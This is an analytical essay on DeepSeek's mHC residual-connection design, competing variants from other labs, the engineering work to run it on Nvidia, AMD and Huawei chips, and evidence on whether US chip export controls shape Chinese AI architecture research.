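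The Qwen team also compared weights that are the same for every token with weights that depend on the token. Fixed weights lowered the loss by 0.021 and raised the average score by 1.6 points. Making them depend on the token lowered the loss by only another 0.002 but raised the average score by another 2.0 points. Compute-equivalent gains, which are based on the loss alone, may therefore understate how much mHC improves benchmark scores.

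Gated Residual also suggests why several streams help. In a single stream, early outputs make up a shrinking share of the total as later layers add theirs. Because Gated Residual's streams never mix, the team could trace how much each sublayer contributes to the input of every later one. In a 20-layer model with four streams, one stream preserved the output of the first layer almost unchanged, while the other three mostly carried information over a few layers. The first sublayer supplied 13.8% of the input to attention in layer 15, compared with 2.0% in an otherwise identical model with one stream.

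### Three objections to doubly stochastic mixing

Other researchers kept the mixing and tried to improve it. They objected that 20 Sinkhorn–Knopp rounds take time and don't always produce a doubly stochastic matrix, and that doubly stochastic matrices limit what the model can do.

Yang and Gao had already measured the approximation error in small models. Zhang and colleagues found it again in a 230-billion-parameter model, trained at ten times the normal learning rate to imitate the instabilities of a very large run. With mHC, the size of the gradient spiked to about 1.9 million, while the version without mixing stayed stable. One mixing matrix had row sums of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 after 20 rounds, and made the signal 38% larger. However, the extreme values seem to have started outside the mixing. In one case, an expert layer turned inputs with a typical size of 0.3 into outputs of about 23,000,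 which the mixing could then enlarge further. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why DeepSeek limited the numbers inside V4's experts. The test shows a weakness under stress, but it doesn't show that mHC is likely to fail in a real run, because no lab would choose such a learning rate for one.

*go-mHC* (Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan, 2026) avoids the error by building the matrix from an orthogonal one. The squares of the entries in each row and column of an orthogonal matrix add up to 1, so squaring every entry gives a doubly stochastic matrix without any rounds. For example, the rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) become (0.64, 0.36) and (0.36, 0.64).

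With more than two streams, squaring can't produce every doubly stochastic matrix. By default, go-mHC therefore starts with an orthogonal matrix twice as wide as the one it needs, squares each entry, adds up the squares in each 2 × 2 block and halves the sum. This takes 28 learned numbers for four streams and 120 for eight, whereas Yang and Gao's exact method needs 40,320 for eight. On artificial tasks that involve only mixing streams, go-mHC learned up to ten times faster than the alternatives. The language model used to test it had 30 million parameters, a nine-hundredth of the size of DeepSeek's largest test model, so its value for large models is unproven.

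The rounds slow training mainly in small models. Zhang and colleagues timed eight-layer models of different widths with efficient code. At a width of 1,024, mHC added 26.8% to training time and the version without mixing added 10.1%. At 6,144, close to V4-Pro's width, both added about 7.0%. Wang and Qiu's Newton method, which speeds up the calculation of the mixing matrix, could therefore save a lot of time when training a small model, but would hardly change the training time of a frontier model.

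In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) object that doubly stochastic mixing can limit a model's expressiveness. Because this mixing tends to make the streams more alike, they argue, a model may learn to avoid it. In a 28-layer model with 750 million parameters, the learned matrices barely mixed the streams, which developed much as they did in a model with mixing switched off.

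Their alternative allows negative entries, but rows and columns still sum to 1 and the matrix still can't amplify a signal. With four streams, for instance, each new stream could be half the sum of the other three minus half of its own old value. Streams of 4, 0, 0 and 0 would become −2, 2, 2 and 2. The total is still 4 and the sum of squares is still 16, so the streams have exchanged a lot of information without becoming more alike overall. Replacing every stream with the average would give 1, 1, 1 and 1, erasing their differences.

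Liu and colleagues report better benchmark scores with their method than with mHC and two of its exact variants. However, the tests at 15 and 25 billion parameters suggest there is little to gain at larger sizes. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, even unconstrained mixing lowered the loss by only 0.002 compared with mHC. The Qwen team found no significant benefit from mixing once reading and writing were flexible enough.

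### Running mHC on other software

mHC needs its own kernels, and several companies struggled to write them for V4. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, describe the worst case, which involved Nvidia's own inference software, TensorRT-LLM. Its mHC kernel assumed streams of 4,096 numbers, as in V4-Flash. V4-Pro's streams have 7,168, so the software stopped with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced the message but didn't adapt the kernel.

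For more than a week, TensorRT-LLM ran V4-Pro at its default settings without crashing, but it corrupted the streams and produced invalid text. SemiAnalysis, where Shan and colleagues work, traced the fault to the mismatched width and wrote the fix, which Nvidia adopted. Two open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, had run the model on Nvidia chips from the first day.

AMD had more trouble. The mHC kernel crashed in its inference engine, ATOM, because of a memory allocation bug, and engineers had to use slow general-purpose code instead. With SGLang, AMD's MI355X chip at first produced only one or two tokens per second per user. Within about a month, AMD's engineers had increased throughput more than a hundredfold. New mHC kernels were one of several large improvements, and they made the MI355X faster than Nvidia's H200 in some settings. mHC was only part of the problem, because V4's attention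 and expert layers also needed new code.

Huawei had received the model early. Its software worked on the day of release, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips from then on, according to Shan and colleagues. mHC, which depends on special kernels, ran on a Chinese chip before it ran well on AMD's.

### Which labs have adopted it

Chinese labs have widely accepted the idea of changing the residual connection, but several chose something other than mHC for their large models:

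| Lab | Model | What replaced the ordinary residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro and V4-Flash | mHC with four streams |
| Tencent | Hy4 preview | Four streams without mixing |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated Residual with four streams, without mixing |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Attention residuals |

Zhang and colleagues also cite GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as a model with some form of hyper-connections, but don't describe its design.

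Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, not counting its separate lookup tables, and uses 6 billion per token. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that its full training run had no loss spikes and needed no limits on the numbers inside the experts, whereas V4's training had spikes and needed limits. The team attributes part of this stability to the gate that controls how sublayers read the streams, and left out mixing partly because it could cause instability. The model's streams can also be stored in 8 bits instead of 16 with almost no loss of quality, which halves the memory traffic they cause. This addresses mHC's main overhead more directly than a faster Sinkhorn–Knopp step would.

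The evidence for mHC at full size is still limited. The Qwen team's comparison took about 10²² operations per model, by the usual rule of thumb. That is roughly one and a half times as much as DeepSeek's largest published comparison, but only about a thousandth of V4-Pro's training. The 230-billion-parameter stress test was much larger, but it measured stability, not quality.

None of these papers names a lab outside China that has used mHC in a large model. Researchers at American universities have trained mHC models with under a billion parameters. Nvidia publishes the design of its large Nemotron 3 Ultra. Raschka attributes that model's efficiency to its sequence layers, expert routing, number formats and serving system, and doesn't mention mHC. The designs of the leading closed American models are secret.

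## By December 2026: do export controls steer architecture research?

DeepSeek designed part of V3 around the H800's slow links, but mHC needs more memory traffic and communication than an ordinary model. The controls could still have a more general effect if a chip shortage makes Chinese labs work harder on model design than they otherwise would. Analysts disagree about whether it does and how much that would matter.

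### Three views of the controls

One view is that scarcity makes Chinese labs inventive, so the controls partly defeat their own purpose. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which used Tencent as its main example, argued that Chinese labs had trained leading models on chips that the rules allowed, including the H20, and that better software could therefore overcome hardware limits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls DeepSeek "an example of countering restrictions with innovation". Jensen Huang, whose company loses sales because of the controls, said in May 2025 that they had failed and had spurred Chinese developers on.

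*Whack-a-Chip* also argued that large Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips. That supports its conclusion that the controls don't work, but it weakens the explanation that scarcity makes labs inventive, because a lab with plenty of smuggled or rented chips has less need to be.

Others think the controls still constrain Chinese labs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs, and that labs tend to spend such savings on more capable models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the arithmetic behind this view is simple. Suppose one lab has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000, and both adopt a method that makes each chip do the work of 1.2. They now have the equivalent of 120,000 and 12,000 chips, which is still a ratio of ten to one. The smaller lab would improve that ratio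 only by keeping the method secret, and DeepSeek publishes its methods. Researchers also need chips for experiments, so a shortage may slow the search for better designs.

A more sceptical view is that the controls explain little about what Chinese labs research. CSIS came close to this view when it objected that every leading AI company works on efficiency.

These views overlap, since a shortage could change what labs work on and still leave them behind. But they predict different things:

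| View | Methods that Chinese labs develop | Labs with free access to chips | Effect of publishing a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity makes labs inventive | Mainly ones that save the scarce resource | Work less on the same problems | Narrows the gap |
| The controls still bind | No clear prediction | Improve too, and can adopt Chinese methods | Leaves the gap about the same |
| The controls explain little | Much the same as elsewhere | Do similar work at about the same time | Depends on who adopts it |

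For the controls to defeat themselves, the efficiency gains must also be large enough to offset the slower chips. An H100 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as an H20. After accounting for its overhead, mHC reduces the chip time needed by a factor of about 1.16, so a lab would need about 13 separate improvements of that size to make up the difference (1.16¹³ ≈ 6.9). Chinese labs have made many improvements since 2022, but so have their competitors.

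### What economists expect from a shortage

The scarcity view is based on an idea economists call induced innovation. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

The H800 shows how this could work. Suppose a training step on H100s takes 90 milliseconds of calculation and 10 of communication inside the machine, and the chips can't do both at once. The H800 calculates just as fast, but its link is 2.25 times slower. An engineer has time to develop one of two improvements:

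| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation (ms) | 90 | 90 |
| Communication (ms) | 10 | 22.5 |
| Total (ms) | 100 | 112.5 |
| Time saved by halving communication | 5% | 10% |
| Time saved by cutting calculation by a tenth | 9% | 8% |

An engineer using H100s should reduce calculation, while one using H800s should reduce communication. The 2022 rule gave DeepSeek this kind of incentive. A general shortage of chips doesn't favour either improvement, because it makes every saved millisecond more valuable, however it is saved. This fits the economist W. E. G. Salter's 1960 objection that a company wants to lower its total costs and doesn't care which input it saves.

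Daron Acemoglu's later work on the direction of technical change identifies another incentive, which favours the lab with more chips. Scarcity raises the price of an input and so encourages saving it, but an invention is also worth more when there is more of the input for it to improve. A method that frees a tenth of a lab's chips frees 200 at a lab with 2,000 and 10,000 at a lab with 100,000. Unless each chip is worth 50 times as much to the smaller lab, the larger one has more reason to pay for the research.

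The best historical parallel is probably the American Civil War, which cut off most of Britain's supply of American cotton from 1861. The economist W. Walker Hanlon found that British inventors responded with machines for preparing Indian cotton, the main substitute, which was harder to clean. DeepSeek's software for Huawei's chips resembles this adaptation to a substitute much more than mHC does.

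Restrictions can also reduce invention. Chinese companies that the US put on its Entity List, which limits what American firms may sell them, later filed fewer and lower-quality patents.

### Google released a model with four streams first

Google researchers published AltUp, a way to widen the residual stream, in January 2023, 20 months before ByteDance published hyper-connections. Google has plenty of chips, so its early work is evidence against scarcity as the explanation for the interest in residual connections.

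AltUp divides a wide stream into several blocks of normal width. At each layer, the model first predicts the new value of every block as a weighted mix of all the old ones. It then runs the layer on only one block and uses the difference between the result and the prediction to correct all the blocks, with a learned weight for each. The prediction and correction weights have nearly the same function as the mixing and write weights in hyper-connections.

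Google used AltUp with four blocks in Gemma 3n, an open model it released in June 2025, six months before DeepSeek published the mHC paper. Google designed Gemma 3n for phones and laptops, where memory is scarce for reasons unrelated to trade policy.

The mHC paper cites two other Google methods. One of them, LAuReL, from November 2024, replaces the plain sum *x* + *F*(*x*) with a learned version. Its simplest form learns how much weight to give each of the two terms, and another form adds a small learned transformation of *x*. Google's researchers reported improvements of 2.5% to 20% on various benchmarks in language models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, with at most 0.1% more parameters. Gemma 3n uses LAuReL too.

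DeepCrossAttention, from February 2025, lets each layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights that depend on the token. Moonshot's attention residuals later worked similarly. The Google team reported reaching the same model quality up to three times faster. Like ByteDance's figure of 1.8, this was the best result from fairly small models.

Other American researchers worked on the constraint. In September 2025 Jeremy Bernstein of Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up, published an essay, *Modular Manifolds*, about restricting the large weight matrices inside a model's layers, whereas mHC restricts the small matrices that mix the streams. Bernstein's method keeps every singular value in these weight matrices at 1, so that they can't stretch or shrink a signal, and uses an optimiser that makes each adjustment within this restriction. Like mHC, the method is meant to stop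 numbers from growing or vanishing as they pass through the model. But Bernstein tested it only on a small image classifier, so his work resembles mHC more in its mathematics than in its engineering.

Ideas in this field also cross borders easily. Bernstein helped develop Muon, a 2024 optimiser that needs fewer training steps than the usual one. Muon came from American researchers with good access to chips, and it is one of the more useful efficiency methods of recent years. The Chinese lab Moonshot was among the first to use it at scale, adapting it in 2025 for a model with a trillion parameters.

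The origin of hyper-connections also fits poorly with the scarcity view. ByteDance, which published the method in 2024, was one of the best-supplied companies in China. The research firm Omdia estimated that it ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year, more than a hundred times the number in the cluster that trained V3.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese labs have pushed quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit integers in November 2025. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released its gpt-oss models with most of their parameters in a 4-bit floating-point format. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate directly in 4-bit floating point and the older chips common in China cannot, which may be why Moonshot chose integers. As with V3, the available hardware seems to have affected a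 detail of the design, but labs in both countries had reasons to use 4 bits.

All this is strong evidence that research on residual connections doesn't need a chip shortage. It is weaker evidence on whether a shortage makes labs more willing to try the results in their most important models. Four Chinese labs have tried them in large models, whereas Gemma 3n is small, but the leading American labs may also have tried them in large models without publishing it.

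### How fast American labs improve their algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a lab needs to reach the same capability as before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this measure includes gains from better training data, so the name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading. Some of the largest gains came before the US export controls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* emphasizes the switch in 2017 and 2018 to the transformer, which Google researchers invented and nearly all language models use.

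Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the recent rate. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability a lab gains from more compute, and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama gave an average *k* of 0.168. The comparisons stayed within a generation because its models share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

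The estimate can range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50, depending on which generation of Llama supplies *k*. All the notable models for which Ho and colleagues list scores come from American companies, which faced no export controls on their chips.

At a sixfold improvement a year, mHC's 1.16-fold net gain amounts to about 30 days of progress, or seven weeks at an earlier estimate of threefold a year. This is a good result for one change to a model, but it isn't large enough to suggest that Chinese labs have found a separate, more efficient path. The comparison is rough because the capability score also reflects post-training, including the reasoning methods that spread in late 2024.

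Figures from Anthropic have since given a rare view inside an American lab. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pre-training losses of the company's models. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 listed them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

| Model | Date | Pre-training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
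| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | – | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The losses aren't comparable with DeepSeek's, because the companies measure them on different text. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan concluded that improved algorithms had contributed more than compute to the growth in capability. Anthropic can buy Nvidia's best chips, so a shortage imposed by export controls can't explain its progress.

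Architecture may be a small part of that progress. The three Sonnet models had almost the same pre-training loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. A method like mHC lowers pre-training loss but does not directly improve the reinforcement learning that follows.

By the rule of thumb, V4-Pro's training took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit that most Claude models stayed under. The gap between DeepSeek's and Anthropic's final training runs may therefore be smaller than the gap between their chip supplies. Even so, Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A shortage could hurt a Chinese lab more in these areas than in the final run.

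### How much compute the research needs

Testing a new architecture can take little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and worked out how much compute the original experiments for each had used. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s, and a quarter required a negligible number of operations. Barnett concluded that US export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already had enough hardware.

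The mHC paper fits this finding. Its published training runs at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters add up to about 3 × 10²² operations, including the comparison models and the two trillion-token runs. V3's cluster could have done them all in roughly ten hours. Even eight H100s running at 40% of their peak would have needed about three and a half months.

But Barnett could count only published experiments, and researchers rarely report the many ideas that fail. If DeepSeek had tested 20 ideas as thoroughly as mHC, the tests would have taken 6 × 10²³ operations in total, or about nine days on V3's cluster. DeepSeek could have spared that much computing time, though doing so would have delayed other work.

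Testing at full size takes far more compute. To measure what mHC contributes to V4-Pro, DeepSeek would have to train the model a second time without it, which would take V3's cluster more than four months. Few labs would use that much compute on a comparison. A lab with more chips can at least run tests at a tenth or a fifth of full size and drop the components that don't help. DeepSeek had not yet done this pruning when it released V4, perhaps because it was short of chips or under pressure to release the model.

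Barnett also found that the compute used to develop a typical innovation, leaving out negligible cases, grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the hardware capacity used grew a little over twofold. If these trends continued, the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028. DeepSeek and Alibaba could easily manage that, but it would be harder for a university in China or the US.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that the controls slow research. They have probably had little effect on the invention of methods like mHC, but more on how thoroughly a lab can check them before a large training run. Barnett also expected scarcity to shift innovation towards methods that take less compute to develop. Changing the residual connection is one of these, since researchers can measure its effect on the loss in small models.

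### What Chinese researchers say about chips

Chinese researchers openly complain about the chip shortage. The American AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026. He reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that they were desperate for more Nvidia chips and that "everyone is limited in progress by not having more of it". The labs spoke well of chips from Huawei and others for running finished models, but Nvidia's remained the standard for training.

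At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, complained that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to research on next-generation models, while his own team needed most of its compute just to deliver its products. He also asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor, which is close to the disagreement over export controls.

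DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to fix this with more compute. So, at least for factual knowledge, it didn't expect better architecture to substitute for compute. V4-Pro, which was trained with more compute, did improve most in this area.

All these statements support the view that the controls still constrain Chinese labs, though China's own import restrictions had contributed to the chip shortage by then. They are much weaker evidence that the shortage decides what labs study. Lambert doesn't report anyone choosing an architecture because of it. He attributes the labs' success mainly to their working culture, in which young researchers, many still students, do a lot of unglamorous work on every part of the model and are less attached to their own ideas than many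 American researchers. He found that Chinese and American labs look largely similar in their models, methods and ingredients.

Lambert's impressions have limits. DeepSeek isn't among the labs he thanks by name. Another member of the group warned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were trying hard to make a good impression. A researcher at one of the labs replied to Lambert that the rivalry between labs was real, and that people probably hadn't wanted to show it to a visitor. The complaints about chips should also be treated with some caution, because Chinese labs would benefit if Washington relaxed the controls, though they would also have good reason to complain if the shortage were as bad as they say.

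Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), by a third traveller, reports that interns at these labs have full access to data and computing power for their own experiments. Liang Wenfeng said much the same about DeepSeek's staff in 2024. This doesn't contradict the complaints, since a lab can have too few chips for large training runs but enough for small tests. These accounts suggest that a young researcher with an idea like hyper-connections could test it.

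### Counting papers before and after the rules

There is little quantitative research on how chip controls affect what Chinese scientists study. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, come closest. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for phrases about saving resources, such as "low-bit", "training cost" and "memory footprint", and sorted the papers into six topics. For each topic and quarter, they calculated

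(China − US, this quarter) − (China − US, third quarter of 2022)

Using the last quarter before the first chip rule as the baseline, Jin and colleagues found that China's output rose relative to that of the US in several areas, including compression, efficient fine-tuning, faster inference and AI on small devices. This fits the scarcity view, though they describe it cautiously as an association.

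This result is weak evidence that the export controls caused the change. The formula uses the number of papers, counted once for each author, instead of each topic's share of a country's research. Suppose China had 1,000 such entries in the baseline quarter and the US had 800. If total AI research then doubled in China and grew by half in the US, with no change in what either country studied, the numbers would be 2,000 and 1,200. The formula would give (2,000 − 1,200) − (1,000 − 800) = 600, which would look like a large shift towards efficiency. China's AI output did grow quickly in these years.

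The timing is also a problem. The data begin only three quarters before the first rule, too short a period to show whether China was already moving ahead in these topics. Less than eight weeks after that rule, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew researchers everywhere to large language models and to the problem of running them cheaply.

Jin and colleagues emphasise topics that mostly help people adapt or run finished models. They also counted papers on training efficiency but didn't single that topic out. The mHC paper's abstract contains none of the phrases on their lists, so their method would probably have missed the paper.

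Their most precise numbers concern software. They measured how often people copied ("forked") code repositories on GitHub in the weeks around four US policy announcements, including the chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024. For repositories related to language models, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per repository in the group they associate with China, and by 0.012 in the American group. However, they assigned each copy to a country by the time of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese and everything later as American.

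GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, so if the team didn't convert it, the "Chinese" group includes Europe's entire working day and the American morning. The group also covers 18 of the day's 24 hours, so if copying were spread evenly over the day, the same percentage increase everywhere would look three times as large in that group as in the American one. The reported difference is twelvefold, so this can't explain all of it, but the size of any Chinese response is uncertain. The result also concerns the use of open models and isn't direct evidence about architecture research.

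### Habit, money and publicity

DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that was already optimising its computers before the export controls. That experience probably helps to explain why DeepSeek could write the special kernels that keep mHC's overhead low. It doesn't explain why Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, which didn't come out of hedge funds, also redesigned the residual connection.

Chinese AI companies also face ordinary cost pressure. They have had less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, and DeepSeek's cheap V2 model set off a price war in China in May 2024. A company that earns little from each user needs models that are cheap to run, even if it can buy any chip. Export controls add to this pressure by making chips harder and more expensive to get, so their effect is hard to separate from that of a small budget. Liang's statement that money had never been DeepSeek's problem suggests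 that chips mattered more there, at least in 2024.

DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026 may help separate the effects of scarce money from those of scarce chips. If a lack of money drove its efficient designs, the company should put less effort into saving compute now that it has billions of dollars. If it still can't get enough chips, its incentives will have changed much less. V5 should give a first indication, although a habit of careful engineering could outlast both shortages.

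Publication habits also skew the comparison, because Chinese labs describe their architectures in detail while the leading American labs mostly don't. Suppose labs in each country develop ten efficiency methods in a year, and the Chinese labs publish eight and the American labs two. Readers will see four Chinese methods for every American one, even though both countries developed the same number.

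American labs do hold back such information. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, saw internal evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Kaplan also noted that labs rarely share data on their pre-training losses.

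The controls may have affected how open Chinese labs are. Jin and colleagues argue that when access to foreign technology is uncertain, Chinese companies and officials have more reason to favour models that anyone can download and adapt. Lambert heard more practical reasons for openness, such as getting feedback from outside developers. If the controls encouraged openness, they may have changed what Chinese labs publish more than what they study, and readers couldn't easily tell which had changed from the published papers.

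### What the gap between open and closed models can't settle

How far Chinese models are behind is an easy but possibly misleading measure of the controls. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model available to the public, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

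The size of the gap depends on the date and the measure. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period it comes from.

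These estimates also compare only public models, as Raschka points out. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have better internal models too.

The gap between open and closed models also does not isolate the effect of chip access. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon designs its own AI chips and faces no limit on buying Nvidia's. A company with plenty of chips can still release a weaker open model than a Chinese start-up, whether because of its research, its data, or how much it wanted to spend on a model it gives away.

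Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show what caused it. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, 93 days of progress is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as much compute (6^(93/365)). A lab could get the same score with algorithms as good as its rivals' and 1.6 times less training compute, with equal compute and algorithms three months out of date, or with better algorithms and an even larger shortage of compute.
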